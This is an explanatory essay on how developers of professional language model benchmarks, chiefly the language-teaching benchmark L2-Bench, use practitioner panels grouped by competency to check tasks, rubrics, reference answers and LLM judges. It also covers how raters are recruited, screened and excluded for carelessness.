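# Validating language model benchmarks with expert panels grouped by competency

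## What does an expert panel check in a benchmark?

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a metric for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the task and metric as together standing for a phenomenon that nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning. School arithmetic is easy to score because each problem has one right number, which a program can compare with the model's answer. Professional work is harder to score. Two good lesson plans may not share a sentence, and a computer scientist who has never taught a class is poorly placed to judge which is better or whether a teacher would ask for either. Developers of benchmarks for professional work therefore ask practitioners in the field to check the tasks and the scoring. These practitioners form the validation panel, and each member is called a rater.

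### What an item contains

In one request from L2-Bench, a 2026 benchmark for second-language teaching, a teacher with a 250-word text about the use of AI in music asks for help planning a 45-minute lesson for a class of teenagers. The students are at level B1, an intermediate level on the six-level European scale of language proficiency. The model under test writes a plan, which then needs a score.

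The score comes from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The rubric printed in *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 points for a complete 45-minute plan, 8 for activities that use the text and 6 for realistic timings. Knight (2026) explains in *How can we decide whether an AI tool or system is effective* that some criteria apply to only one task, some to every task that calls on the same skill, and some, such as suitability for the learners' age, to all tasks. Certain criteria have negative weights, so an answer that ignores cultural sensitivities, for example, loses points.

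Each criterion is pass or fail. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call rubrics of this kind atomic, as distinct from holistic rubrics, which give one overall verdict, and analytic rubrics, which give a separate score for each of several dimensions. The L2-Bench team chose pass or fail because both people and models have difficulty applying neighbouring points on a longer scale consistently. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. The ten weights printed for the lesson-plan item add up to 68. A plan that ignored the text and had unrealistic timings, but met every other criterion, would get 54 points out of 68, or 79% (own calculation from the published weights).

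The task also comes with a reference answer, meant as an example of a good response. The task, rubric and reference answer together make up an item. Paying people to score thousands of answers for every new model would be too expensive, so an LLM judge, a language model that applies the rubric in place of a person, does the routine scoring. L2-Bench uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge. The judge receives the request, the reference answer, the answer under test and a single criterion, and outputs "true" or "false".

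### L2-Bench

L2 stands for second language. The project began in 2025, according to Oxford University Press' *About Us* page, and the publisher's staff built the benchmark with Wm. Matthew Kennedy of the Oxford Internet Institute. Two papers document it. The methods paper, *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), came out in spring 2026. It describes how the team made the items, reports a pilot in which 39 postgraduate students rated 325 of them, and sets out the plan for a larger study with practitioners. The results paper of July 2026 reports that study, in which 221 practitioners rated 474 items, and gives nine models' scores on 1,000 items. The team then released the items, which *How capable is AI in language education?* (Edgell, Pattis and Knight, 2026) announced on 23 July. Because both the plan and the results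 are public, anyone can compare them, which is rare.

### Four things to check

A panel can check the task, the criteria, the reference answer and the LLM judge. A good result on one is weak evidence that the others are good. A realistic task can have useless criteria, and an LLM judge can apply bad criteria exactly as an expert would. L2-Bench covers all four in three stages, which a rater completes in order for each item.

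| Object of the check | Question for the rater | Stage in L2-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Is this a request that arises in real teaching? | A: rating from 1 to 5 |
| Criteria | Do they tell good answers from poor ones? | A: rating from 1 to 5 |
| Reference answer | Which of these two answers is better? | B: blind choice between the reference answer and a model's answer |
| LLM judge | Does this answer meet this criterion? | C: pass or fail on each criterion, for comparison with the judge's verdicts |

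Stages A and C take about ten minutes each and Stage B about five. Green (2026), in *AI in L2 Education Research Call for Participants*, invited language educators to do four items in roughly an hour, and people who gave only that hour did Stages A and B. Only those who offered three and a half hours or more did Stage C, so fewer people checked the judge than checked the tasks.

**The task.** Experts rate whether each task is authentic, to guard against a benchmark of puzzles that no practitioner meets. But a panel could find every task realistic even if the benchmark as a whole misrepresents the job. In L2-Bench, a teacher makes the request in 71% of the tasks and a learner in 9%, and rating tasks one at a time can't show whether that mix is right. Some developers also ask experts whether a task can actually be carried out. In *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 71 experts from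 eight professional domains judged tasks on both realism and feasibility.

L2-Bench asks raters whether they think its criteria would distinguish a good answer from a poor one. In *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial work, evaluators test this by applying each rubric to pieces of work known to differ in quality, one by a human expert and at least one by a model, and checking whether the scores reflect the difference. This is better evidence than an opinion, provided that the developers know which piece is better and have not just assumed that the expert's is.

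A third method is to check the rubric line by line. For *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, an independent expert marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and the experts agreed with 93.9% of them. High agreement does not rule out two faults. The rubric may lack a criterion it needs, or it may include a correct criterion that every answer meets. Edgell and colleagues found that models almost always pass the L2-Bench criteria on surface matters such as formatting and staying on topic. An expert might agree with all of these criteria even though they do little to distinguish one model from another.

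The reviewers of *OfficeTown* looked for missing and redundant criteria as well as wrong ones. They made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split across 32,274 criteria, or about 12 for every 100 (own calculation; one criterion may have received several). The rubrics were still candidates, so the rate gives some idea of how many changes experts recommend to a first draft.

A simple program could catch some faults without an expert, such as points that don't match the benchmark's own weights. The lesson-plan item, as printed in the L2-Bench results paper, is labelled as having a teaching context that is only partly specified. The benchmark's table of weights gives 5 points for fitting such a context, but the item awards 10. *FinProBench* runs similar automated checks before any expert review, including one that every explicit requirement in a task has at least one matching criterion.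 It seems sensible to keep a panel's hours for the faults that only a practitioner would notice.

A weak **reference answer** can mislead readers, who take it as a model of good work, and distort scores, because the LLM judge uses it when scoring other answers. The most direct check is to ask experts whether the reference answer is right. For *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), 14 clinicians from seven countries audited a sample of 89 medical questions and could flag a reference answer they disputed or a question that had no answer. They did this separately from any judgement of how models behaved.

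Stage B of L2-Bench was less direct. Raters saw the reference answer and an answer by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, without knowing which was which, and chose one. This only measured which answer they preferred, so an even split could mean that both answers were excellent or that both were mediocre. Raters also had no way to record "no preference". A language model had drafted the reference answers and experts had then revised them, so raters were comparing a revised machine draft with an unrevised one. They also knew from Green's call that they would compare AI responses with "gold-standard" ones.

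The panel checks the LLM judge in Stage C. The rater sees one answer labeled "AI response" and marks it pass or fail on each criterion. The platform randomly shows either the model's answer or the reference answer under the same label, so the team also gets marks on the reference answer and, according to the methods paper, can look for prejudice against AI. The team then compares the raters' verdicts with the judge's.

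*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) distinguishes three ways of using experts to check an LLM judge. Experts can prepare standard outputs to compare the judge's scores against, score the same outputs as the judge, or review a sample of the judge's work afterwards. The review treats the first method as the strongest. L2-Bench's Stage C uses the second. The weakness of that method is that low agreement between the experts and the judge may come from a difficult task rather than a bad judge.

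*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) rejects as insufficient the cheaper option of comparing several LLM judges with one another and leaving people out, because models can agree and all be wrong. It accepts a single human judge only where the judgement rests on widely accepted theory and involves little conflict of values, such as tagging names that contain abbreviations. Judging whether a lesson will engage a class of teenagers doesn't meet those conditions, so it needs a panel.

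### How often the checks are missing

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences up to 2024. The review concerns construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

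The first figure is, if anything, too high, because it includes papers whose authors only argued that their design captured what users want. The reviewers did not count practitioner panels separately, so the share of benchmarks with one is unknown, though it is presumably well below half. But the review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it may not describe more recent benchmarks for professional work. The record looks no better for LLM judges, since 36 of the 49 healthcare studies in the scoping review reported no test of the judge for bias.

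### Why authors should not be the only validators

Experts often work on a benchmark long before any panel sees it. In L2-Bench, specialists in language teaching wrote sample tasks and instructions, a language model drafted more items from them, experts revised the drafts, and a separate expert approved each one. All of these experts are authors, including those who approved items. Validators come later and judge items they did not write.

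An author knows what a task was meant to say and so misses ambiguities that would confuse someone else. Circularity is a more serious problem. One team's idea of good teaching shapes the task, the criteria and the reference answer, and the L2-Bench team designs its reference answers to earn the maximum score on the rubric. If an author then scores the reference answer and it passes, this shows only that the parts are consistent with each other, which they would be even if the team's idea of good teaching were wrong. Authors also have an interest in the outcome. Outside validators reduce these problems but don't remove them, and 35 of L2-Bench's 221 raters were the publisher's staff.

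Authors still have an advantage over raters because they know what each criterion is for, whereas a rater with ten minutes may misread it. A low rating also does not fix an item. The experts behind *OfficeTown* proposed fixes, but an expert who rewrites a criterion becomes one of its authors and can no longer check it independently. A separate review followed their work, which is probably the right order.

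### Dividing the work among raters

The lesson-plan item needs a rater who plans lessons. Another item may require an exam with a mark scheme, which many good teachers have never written. Edgell and colleagues define a competency as the combination of knowledge, skills and attitudes that a role requires. In practice, it is a distinct part of professional skill, such as creating assessments. L2-Bench tags its items to twelve competencies. Stratification means dividing the panel into groups by expertise and deciding which competencies each group will rate.

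The methods paper gives two aims for this division. The first is specialist coverage, which means that each item has enough raters who are expert in its competency. The second is cross-validation, which means that practitioners of different backgrounds rate the same item independently. (This is unrelated to cross-validation in machine learning, which tests a model on data held back from its training.) For example, a test developer can tell whether a mark scheme is technically sound, while a classroom teacher may notice that nobody could use it with thirty pupils.

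Dividing the panel also makes it harder to adjust for rater severity, a rater's stable tendency to score higher or lower than others on the same items. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate three items from 1 to 5. Ana gives 5, 4 and 3, and Ben gives 4, 3 and 2. They rank the items the same way, but Ben scores each one a point lower. Because they rated the same items, anyone can see that Ben is stricter and adjust for it. Now suppose Ana rates only lesson planning items and Ben only assessment items, and their averages are 4 and 3. The assessment items may be worse, or Ben may be stricter, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

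## How are a field's competencies defined and practitioners matched to them?

Developers list the field's competencies, tag the items by competency, define groups of practitioners, and draw up a table of which group may rate which competency. For example, before Ana can rate lesson planning and Ben can rate assessment, developers have to decide that these are separate competencies, work out which items belong to each, and establish what Ana and Ben are good at. Early mistakes affect the later steps. If the list leaves out a competency, there will be no items for it, and nobody will look for raters who have it.

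### Listing the competencies

To define the competencies for L2-Bench, Edgell and colleagues started with existing professional frameworks, which describe what language teachers should be able to do and are used mainly for training and accreditation. They compared five, including the British Council's framework for teachers and one for writers of teaching materials, and looked for skills that recurred. They favoured skills that go beyond looking things up, because they expected factual tasks to distinguish poorly between models.

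The result was twelve competencies: planning a course, planning a lesson, planning an activity, managing activities in class, presenting language points, acting as a conversation partner, evaluating a student's performance, giving feedback, tracking progress, managing the social and emotional side of learning, creating assessments, and supporting teachers' professional development.

The team also wrote trial tasks for each competency before settling its definition, which exposed gaps. Frameworks for human teachers leave out some abilities that a benchmark for language models has to include. For example, they don't cover how to hold a practice conversation with a learner, presumably because any teacher knows how to take turns and respond.

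The twelve competencies have 31 sub-competencies, between one and six each. Giving feedback has five: finding errors and their causes, deciding which matter most, explaining them, suggesting activities that would help, and commenting on what the learner did well. The team added the last of these five after the methods paper. That paper's appendix lists only 30 sub-competencies, although its text already gives the total as 31.

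Each sub-competency has scoring criteria that apply to every task calling on that skill. There are 72 of these criteria, including twelve for lesson planning and two for managing activities. The list of competencies therefore affects the scoring as well as the choice of raters.

Edgell and colleagues call their list of competencies validated because more than 200 practitioners rated its items highly. But ratings of the listed items can't reveal a competency that the list omits. The students in the pilot commented on the list itself and found several sub-competencies oversimplified.

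*MedHELM* (2025), a medical benchmark, tested its categories more directly by asking 29 clinicians from 14 specialties to sort 21 kinds of medical task into five categories, to see whether the categories matched how clinicians think about their work. The clinicians also rated from 1 to 5 how much of routine medical work the list covered. After reading their comments, the developers expanded the list from 98 tasks to 121. A two-part survey takes little work compared with rating hundreds of items, so it seems odd that more teams don't begin with one.

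Another option is to take the divisions from outside the project. For *BizCompass*, a benchmark of business reasoning, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose four academic fields based on business school curricula and earlier research. For the applied half, they used O\*NET, the American classification of occupations, and settled on three roles (analyst, trader and consultant) that by their count span over 80% of business scenarios. Critics can check such choices against a public classification. Using one also limits how far the team's own idea of the profession can shape the benchmark, though someone still has to decide what to leave out.

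### Tagging the items

The L2-Bench team assigns each item a competency before writing it. They produce items in batches of up to 144, with twelve for each competency. This keeps the number of items per competency even, but it doesn't stop the competencies from overlapping.

Activity planning includes writing an answer key, and assessment creation includes writing a mark scheme. The criteria for the two are nearly the same, covering acceptable answers, rubrics where appropriate, and instructions on awarding marks. Yet in the team's plan, content specialists and teachers rate activity planning, while assessment specialists rate assessment creation. A request for a short quiz with an answer key could reasonably be tagged as either, so who checks it would depend on the tag chosen.

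Developers who start from existing questions must add tags afterwards. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.2, to classify health questions along 16 dimensions. To test its consistency, the researchers compared its tags with those of another company's model on 4,967 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. The two models agreed 90.0% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77. Clinicians rated 97% of the tags as reasonable.

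This tagging is probably good enough for sorting thousands of questions, although a tag can be reasonable without being correct. When the two models disagreed, the clinicians preferred neither model's tag, which suggests that some questions fit two tags about equally well. Giving such a question both tags would make sense, so that either kind of specialist could rate it.

### Groups and the coverage table

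The L2-Bench methods paper defines six groups, mostly by occupation. Edgell and colleagues planned for about 710 people in total but used ratings from only 221.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Planned number |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Materials developers, curriculum designers | 150 |
| Assessment | Test developers, evaluation experts | 18 |
| Teaching | Active classroom teachers | 60 |
| Generalist | Education technology professionals, administrators | 360 |
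| Academic | Researchers, teacher trainers | 60 |
| Learner | Advanced users of a second language | 62 |

A second table in the methods paper assigns primary groups to each competency, and backup groups in case the primary groups cannot supply enough raters. The rows below show how much the competencies differ. The last column gives the total planned size of the primary groups (own calculation).

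| Competency | Primary groups | Backup groups | People in primary groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a course, lesson or activity | Content, teaching | Generalist | 210 |
| Acting as a conversation partner | All six | None | 710 |
| Evaluating performance | Teaching, assessment, academic | Content, generalist | 138 |
| Giving feedback | Content, teaching, generalist, learner | None | 632 |
| Managing social and emotional aspects | Teaching, academic | Content, generalist, learner | 120 |
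| Creating assessments | Assessment | Content, after training | 18 |
| Supporting professional development | Academic, teaching | None | 120 |

Creating assessments is the only competency reserved for a single group, and that group is the smallest. It is also the only competency for which the backup raters need training first. Reserving it is easy to defend, because someone who has never built a test may not notice that a mark scheme gives no guidance on half-right answers. The backup raters are textbook writers, who do write exercises with answer keys, but it is unclear how much training they would need to judge a formal exam well.

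Other entries seem less based on skill. It makes sense for learners to rate feedback, since they receive it and can say whether it helps. It is less clear why an administrator should be a primary rater of feedback but only a backup for lesson planning. Generalists made up half of the planned panel, and some of these roles may have been assigned simply to give them enough work.

A list of competencies can also be more detailed than is needed to match raters to them. In the table, planning a course, planning a lesson, planning an activity and managing activities all have the same two primary groups. The twelve competencies in the full table have only seven different sets of primary groups (own calculation). The extra divisions are still useful for reporting where models are weak, but they don't lead to better-suited raters.

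The coverage table has all six groups rating conversation practice, but the content group's list of competencies omits it. A script that compared the two would have caught the mismatch. Such an error matters more once software assigns the items, since it would determine whether 150 people get the conversation practice items.

### From survey answers to competencies

An intake survey records a practitioner's background before the team assigns any items. The team originally planned to use the survey to place each person in one of the six groups, which would determine their competencies. By the time of the study, the team instead had an algorithm that assigned competencies based on each person's answers. Edgell and colleagues reduced the answers to 24 yes/no flags covering current role, previous role, subject specialism, declared expertise and involvement in research. The algorithm then applied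 fixed rules to the flags and limited how many competencies one person could have.

Working from flags has an advantage over working from groups, because people often have experience outside their current group. A test developer who used to teach belongs in the assessment group, and so would never rate a lesson plan under the coverage table. A flag for previous role can allow that teaching experience to be used.

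The results paper describes the kinds of flag but not the rules for assigning them, so a reader can't tell what "assessment specialist" means in the study. Suppose Ana is a classroom teacher who used to write exams but does not list assessment among her areas of expertise. She qualifies if the rule for assessment creation requires either a relevant role or declared expertise, but not if it requires both. Requiring either produces a larger group that includes some weak raters, while requiring both produces a smaller group that leaves out some good ones.

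The definition of assessment competency may have been fairly loose. The plan was for 18 assessment specialists among 710 people, or 2.5%, but the study counted 56 among the 367 practitioners to whom it allocated items, or 15% (own calculations). The planned specialists were test developers and evaluation experts, and many more people might tick a box for assessment than would call themselves either. Alternatively, perhaps recruitment went better than expected, since the team knew that assessment would be the hardest competency to cover.

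When practitioners declare their own expertise, some claim a skill after doing the work only a few times, while others with years of practice hesitate to call themselves experts. If confidence varies with country, seniority or gender, these errors will be systematic, and the group will over-represent people who readily claim expertise.

Yes/no answers also hide how much experience someone has and how recent it is. Someone who writes national exams and someone who writes a weekly vocabulary quiz can both truthfully say that they create assessments, as can someone who last did so in 2005. L2-Bench did record how long its raters had been in education generally, and 85.5% reported more than ten years. But a rater could have spent those years teaching conversation classes, which is little preparation for judging a mark scheme.

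An alternative is to let raters skip any item they don't feel able to judge. The L2-Bench pilot gives a hint of how this might work. The students left 57% of all possible ratings blank, with higher rates for evaluating performance (69%) and professional development (63%). Edgell and colleagues suggest that only students who felt qualified may have answered, so that the ratings they did receive came from people with more expertise.

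The evidence for this is thin. More than half of all ratings were missing, so most of the skipping must have had other causes. The team mentions the time each item took and an awkward platform. Only eight of the 39 students had any teaching experience, so there was little expertise to concentrate. Feeling qualified is also another form of self-declaration, though at least it concerns a particular item rather than a whole field.

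A team could do better by asking about specific work, for example "How many tests with a written mark scheme have you produced in the last three years?" The answers would still be self-reported, but the question would be harder to interpret generously. The team could also use the answers to move the threshold later and see whether the ratings change.

### Two panels that never overlap

Hao and colleagues simplified the matching by dividing the questions and the experts along the same lines. *BizCompass* contains 6,406 knowledge questions and 8,449 applied ones. A panel of 40 subject specialists checked the knowledge questions, with ten people each from finance, economics, statistics and operations management. All of them had at least a master's degree, and 57.5% had a doctorate or were working towards one. A second panel of 30 practitioners, none of whom sat on the first, checked the applied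 questions. It consisted of ten analysts, ten traders and ten consultants, each with a relevant degree and at least three years of verifiable full-time experience.

The team used stratified purposive sampling. They fixed the categories and the number of people in each, then chose people for their qualifications rather than at random. This guarantees that each category has the planned number of people, but it does not make the ten traders representative of traders in general, and ten people are almost certainly too few for that.

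Both panels judged whether an item was clear, but their other questions differed. The specialists considered whether the item tested a central concept, whether it represented the field, and how much reasoning it required. The practitioners considered whether the scenario was realistic, whether it fitted the duties of the role, and how difficult the item was, so the specialists did not have to guess about workplace practice.

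At least two experts independently scored each item. They discussed any item with conflicting decisions or low scores, and the team discarded it if they could not agree after two rounds. The rule is clear and easy to apply, but it may remove questions on which competent professionals disagree for good reasons. Such questions are presumably common in business consulting.

The workload is a greater concern. Each practitioner reviewed about 600 items in two weeks. Over ten eight-hour working days, that allows eight minutes per item if they do nothing else (own calculation). L2-Bench allowed about ten minutes just for rating the task and criteria. Some *BizCompass* items are short multiple-choice questions, but others involve long financial documents.

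Complete separation also has drawbacks. One applied task asks the model to calculate a Sharpe ratio, which measures an investment's return relative to its risk, and then make a recommendation. The practitioners could judge whether the recommendation was realistic, but no member of the statistics panel checked the calculation. As with Ana and Ben, nobody can tell which panel was stricter, because no item went to both.

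### How finely to divide

Defining competencies more narrowly gives each item a better-suited rater but leaves fewer raters for each competency. Suppose a panel has N raters, the field has k competencies, and each rater qualifies for m of them. If the qualifications are spread evenly, each competency has N × m / k raters. If each of L2-Bench's 221 raters qualifies for one competency, each of the twelve competencies has about 18 raters. Matching raters to the 31 sub-competencies instead would leave about seven for each.

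The age group a practitioner teaches also matters, because an expert in teaching adults may misjudge a lesson for six-year-olds. L2-Bench tags its items with six age groups, so matching raters on both competency and age would create 72 combinations, with about three raters for each (own calculations).

Dividing a panel into smaller groups makes it more vulnerable to dropout, though it does not raise the average workload, since each group also has fewer items to rate. About a third of the practitioners invited to rate L2-Bench items did not complete the study. If a group of seven loses a third of its members, fewer than five remain, and one unusually strict member then has a large effect on every score. Groups also vary in size, so some would be much smaller than average.

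Medicine is already divided into specialties, but the panels that check medical benchmarks are often too small to cover them. *LiveMedBench* (2026) breaks down models' results across 38 specialties, but two physicians did the human validation. They agreed closely on the quality of the scoring criteria, but outside their own specialties they may well agree on a criterion that a specialist would reject.

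*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used 14 clinicians from ten specialties. If each clinician belonged to only one specialty, at least six specialties had a single representative (own calculation). The team divided the work by function rather than specialty: two clinicians set the scope, seven wrote the criteria, three verified the evidence and two settled disputes. This meant that different people wrote and checked, but the two who settled disputes must often have ruled on specialties other than their own.

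A small panel can also consist of people with broad expertise. The benchmark in *AI Consilium* (2026) covers cases that require a joint opinion from several medical specialties. Each of its six physicians had expertise in several neighbouring specialties and rated only cases within their own clinical domain. In the formula, broad expertise raises m instead of N. This works as long as the physicians are competent across their whole range, which is less likely the wider the range is.

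The same choice arises with very large panels. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,346 professional tasks in more than 80 categories, grouped into seven domains such as law, finance and healthcare. Its panel had over 1,000 experts, all of whom had passed an entry test, which would average about 12 per category (own calculation). Even so, the second expert who reviewed a rubric only had to come from the same domain, not the same category. That may be close enough for law, but in healthcare it would allow a dermatologist to approve the criteria for a cardiology task.

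*Xpertbench* thus uses fine categories to describe the tasks and coarse ones to choose the reviewers. *PhysicianBench* (2026) is structured similarly, with 100 tasks in 21 subspecialties that its developers gathered into eight specialty groups. Subspecialties average fewer than five tasks each, too few to justify separate panels, while specialty groups average 12 or 13 (own calculation). A team can assign fine tags with little effort and merge them later if too few raters turn up, but splitting a coarse tag after the ratings are in means going back through every item.

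The best reason to give a competency its own raters is that competent people from neighbouring groups would miss faults in its items. Creating assessments probably meets that test, but course planning and lesson planning, which the L2-Bench coverage table treats alike, probably don't. A team that is unsure could have both groups rate a few dozen items and see whether the specialists find faults that the others miss.

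## How are practitioners recruited and screened?

Dividing a panel by competency achieves little if members of the assessment group have never written a mark scheme, or if they click through the items without reading them. Developers try to prevent both problems by choosing where to recruit raters, checking applicants' qualifications and abilities, and monitoring how raters work.

L2-Bench recruited through the publisher's panel of teachers, outside professional networks, and staff. All three were closed networks, which made it harder for strangers to sign up under false pretences. After the intake survey, the team allocated items to 367 people, and 241 took part between 2 and 12 March 2026. The team excluded 20 for apparent carelessness or cheating, leaving 221.

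| Channel | Allocated items | Kept | Share kept (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher panel | 214 | 113 | 53% |
| Outside networks | 102 | 73 | 72% |
| Staff | 51 | 35 | 69% |
| Total | 367 | 221 | 60% |

Members of the teacher panel received their usual rate for an hour's work, while everyone else volunteered. Yet the panel lost the largest share of its members. Exclusions don't explain this, because even if all 20 excluded raters came from the panel, only 62% of its members took part, compared with at least 72% of the people from outside networks and 69% of the staff (own calculation). Perhaps a fee for one hour attracts people with only a mild interest, who then forget or choose to do something else.

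Edgell and colleagues planned to recruit about 15% more people than they needed, which would cover a loss of 13%. But 34% of the 367 people never took part, and exclusions raised the total loss to 40%. At that rate, a team that needs 100 raters has to allocate items to 166 people (own calculations).

### Whom each channel reaches

Teachers recruited through a publisher's panel already have ties to the publisher. They probably know its textbooks and may share its idea of a good lesson. The advantage is that the team knows who they are and can contact them easily.

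Staff are easier still to reach and will do more work. They made up 16% of L2-Bench's raters but probably gave a larger share of the ratings, because L2-Bench asked them for at least three and a half hours each and everyone else for at least one. The ratings show no sign that staff favoured their employer's benchmark. Edgell and colleagues found that staff gave the tasks an average of 4.28 out of 5 for authenticity, slightly below the teacher panel (4.42) and the outside practitioners (4.52).

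Professional networks bring in people with no stake in the publisher, but they over-represent those who are active in the profession and interested in the topic. Teachers who judge AI lesson plans unpaid are presumably more curious about AI than most of their colleagues, or more hostile to it. Networks also tend to supply the same people repeatedly. Two students whom the team recruited for the L2-Bench pilot, mainly because they were available, are also among the practitioners thanked in the results paper. The raters were also geographically concentrated, with 55% coming from five European countries, while the benchmark's tasks are set in 121 countries.

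Paid expert platforms reach well beyond any one institution's contacts. *The AI Productivity Index* (Benchek, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) used 137 experts from Mercor, an online marketplace that supplies professionals to AI companies. They averaged more than seven years in banking, consulting, law or medicine. The project gave priority to people who had labelled data before. This probably produced tidier work, but it also favours people for whom annotation is a second job.

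Platform work suits people who have spare time and need money. Vermes writes in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* that Mercor's contractors are often struggling unemployed workers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton who was about to start a doctorate in literature and wanted extra income when he saw an advertisement for Outlier, another platform. Neither piece is a survey, but busy law firm partners probably sign up at a lower rate than lawyers between jobs. A lawyer who has just lost a job may be an excellent rater, but one who left practice five years ago may not know current practice.

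Higher pay can attract busier people. For *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reports, a vendor recruited 38 annotators at hourly rates that often exceeded those of full-time jobs in their fields. High pay also appeals to people who falsely claim to be qualified.

### Credentials

Degrees and licences are the easiest qualifications to check. The 182 professionals who wrote the tasks for *PRBench* all passed a résumé check and an internal assessment. Those in law had to hold a JD (the standard American law degree) or a foreign equivalent. Those in finance needed a master's degree, the CFA qualification for investment analysts, or at least six years of professional experience.

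These requirements do not guarantee relevant expertise. A JD does not show that someone has practised law, and a new graduate who has never worked in finance would meet the finance requirement. Legal credentials are also local. An American law degree is little help with Polish tenancy law, for example, and the *PRBench* tasks span 114 countries and dependencies.

*Xpertbench* required every expert to have at least three years of practice, and recruited them through direct registration, referrals from other experts, and vendors. Together they held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. About 61% were affiliated with China's leading research universities or its elite specialist ones, a strong academic record that may not be typical of people who do the everyday work in these professions.

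Language teachers are harder to screen this way, because they have no single licence and many good ones learned on the job. Credentials also don't show whether someone can judge items well. All the *ProfBench* annotators had a PhD, an MBA or equivalent work experience, and they averaged 5.24 years of work since their last degree. Reviewers still marked 41.4% of the annotators' criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Strict reviewing accounts for some of that, but a doctorate evidently doesn't prepare people to write rubrics.

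### Tests before entry

*Xpertbench* applicants had to pass a proficiency examination in their own domain and a trial in which they annotated or wrote tasks under the real project's instructions. At least one senior annotator from the domain reviewed each trial, and either sent weak work back for revision or rejected it. The examination should catch applicants who don't know the field, and the trial should catch those who know it but can't follow the guidelines. The trial's outcome depends heavily on the senior annotator, who might fail someone for holding a different but defensible view. The paper's account of recruitment doesn't give a pass rate, so it is unclear how demanding the tests were.

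Benchek and colleagues began with an interview of 30 to 45 minutes. Applicants who did well then took a paid assessment of one to two hours, in which they wrote prompts and rubrics. The assessment tests the work the experts will go on to do. Paying for it is fair, and probably stops some busy applicants from dropping out. Most of the team works for Mercor, however, so this is the company's own account of its vetting.

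Developers can also test whole teams. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), researchers recruited four candidate annotation teams for research tasks and five for coding tasks, then reviewed pilot errors with the teams they selected.

L2-Bench trained its raters instead of giving them an entry test. Raters received slides and a 20-minute recording, and had to tick a box at each login to confirm that they had viewed them. The students in the pilot got five hours of training in person. Raters had promised only an hour, enough for four items, so a 15-minute entry test would have left time for only three.

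A screening test will reject some competent applicants and admit some incompetent ones. Suppose 100 people apply, of whom 60 are competent, and the test passes 90% of the competent applicants and 20% of the rest. It admits 54 competent people and 8 others, so about 87% of those admitted are competent. In general, if p is the share of applicants who are competent, s is the share of competent applicants who pass, and f is the share of the rest who pass, then the competent share of those admitted is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

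A stricter version of the test might pass only 70% of competent applicants and 5% of the rest. The table compares the two versions for 100 applicants, of whom either 60 or 20 are competent (own calculations from assumed figures).

| Competent applicants | Test | Competent people admitted | Others admitted | Competent share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Ordinary | 54 | 8 | 87% |
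| 60 | Stricter | 42 | 2 | 95% |
| 20 | Ordinary | 18 | 16 | 53% |
| 20 | Stricter | 14 | 4 | 78% |

If applicants are plentiful, the stricter test is worth using. It turns away an additional 12 competent people, but the team can replace them by finding 29 more applicants of the same kind. In a rare specialism, there may be no more applicants.

Suppose 30 people had applied for the 18 assessment specialist places in the L2-Bench plan, and 18 of them were competent. The ordinary test would admit about 16 of the competent applicants and two of the others. The stricter test would admit about 13 competent applicants and probably none of the others. The plan called for five ratings on each of roughly 108 assessment items, at about 15 minutes per rating, so each rater would work about seven hours with the ordinary test and ten with the stricter one (own calculations). The plan asked these specialists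 for only about seven hours each, so with the stricter test the team would have to ask for more time or accept fewer ratings per item.

The lower half of the table also shows that if many people who apply as specialists aren't specialists, the ordinary test produces a group in which barely half the members are competent. So a strict test may be most needed for the competency where it would also cause the most problems.

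Two ordinary tests can screen applicants better than one strict test. If applicants must pass both, and the results are independent, about 49 of the 60 competent applicants get through, along with fewer than two of the other 40 (own calculation). This is a good argument for a procedure like the one in *Xpertbench*, though real tests are never fully independent. For example, someone who is good at guessing what assessors want will do well on both.

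### Checks during the work

A qualified rater can still be careless. L2-Bench looked for this after the study with an exclusion protocol in two tiers.

The first tier excluded anyone whose median time per item was under one minute, or who took screenshots at a rate of 50% or more. The second tier was a weighted quality score based on a rater's median time per item, fastest item, total time and screenshot rate. The team then softened this score with a "leniency score" based on the rater's recruitment source, professional affiliation, experience, current role, expertise in English language teaching, and number of areas of expertise.

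The hard rule's minimum time is very lenient. A rater who spent two minutes on an item meant to take 15 would pass. This is reasonable for an automatic exclusion, since hardly anyone could read a task, its criteria and two answers in under a minute.

Screenshots are harder to interpret, and Edgell and colleagues don't explain why taking them counted against a rater. A rater could use a screenshot to quickly give a whole item to a chatbot, or to leak the item before release. But a conscientious rater might take one to keep a long rubric in view while reading an answer. Screening for screenshots also misses anyone who photographs the screen with a phone.

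Edgell and colleagues say the 20 excluded raters showed signs of cheating or "straight-lining", which means giving the same answer to every question. But the signals they list concern only time and screenshots, not the ratings. Straight-lining would be hard to prove anyway, because most items got high marks, and a rater who gives four items a 5 may think all four are good.

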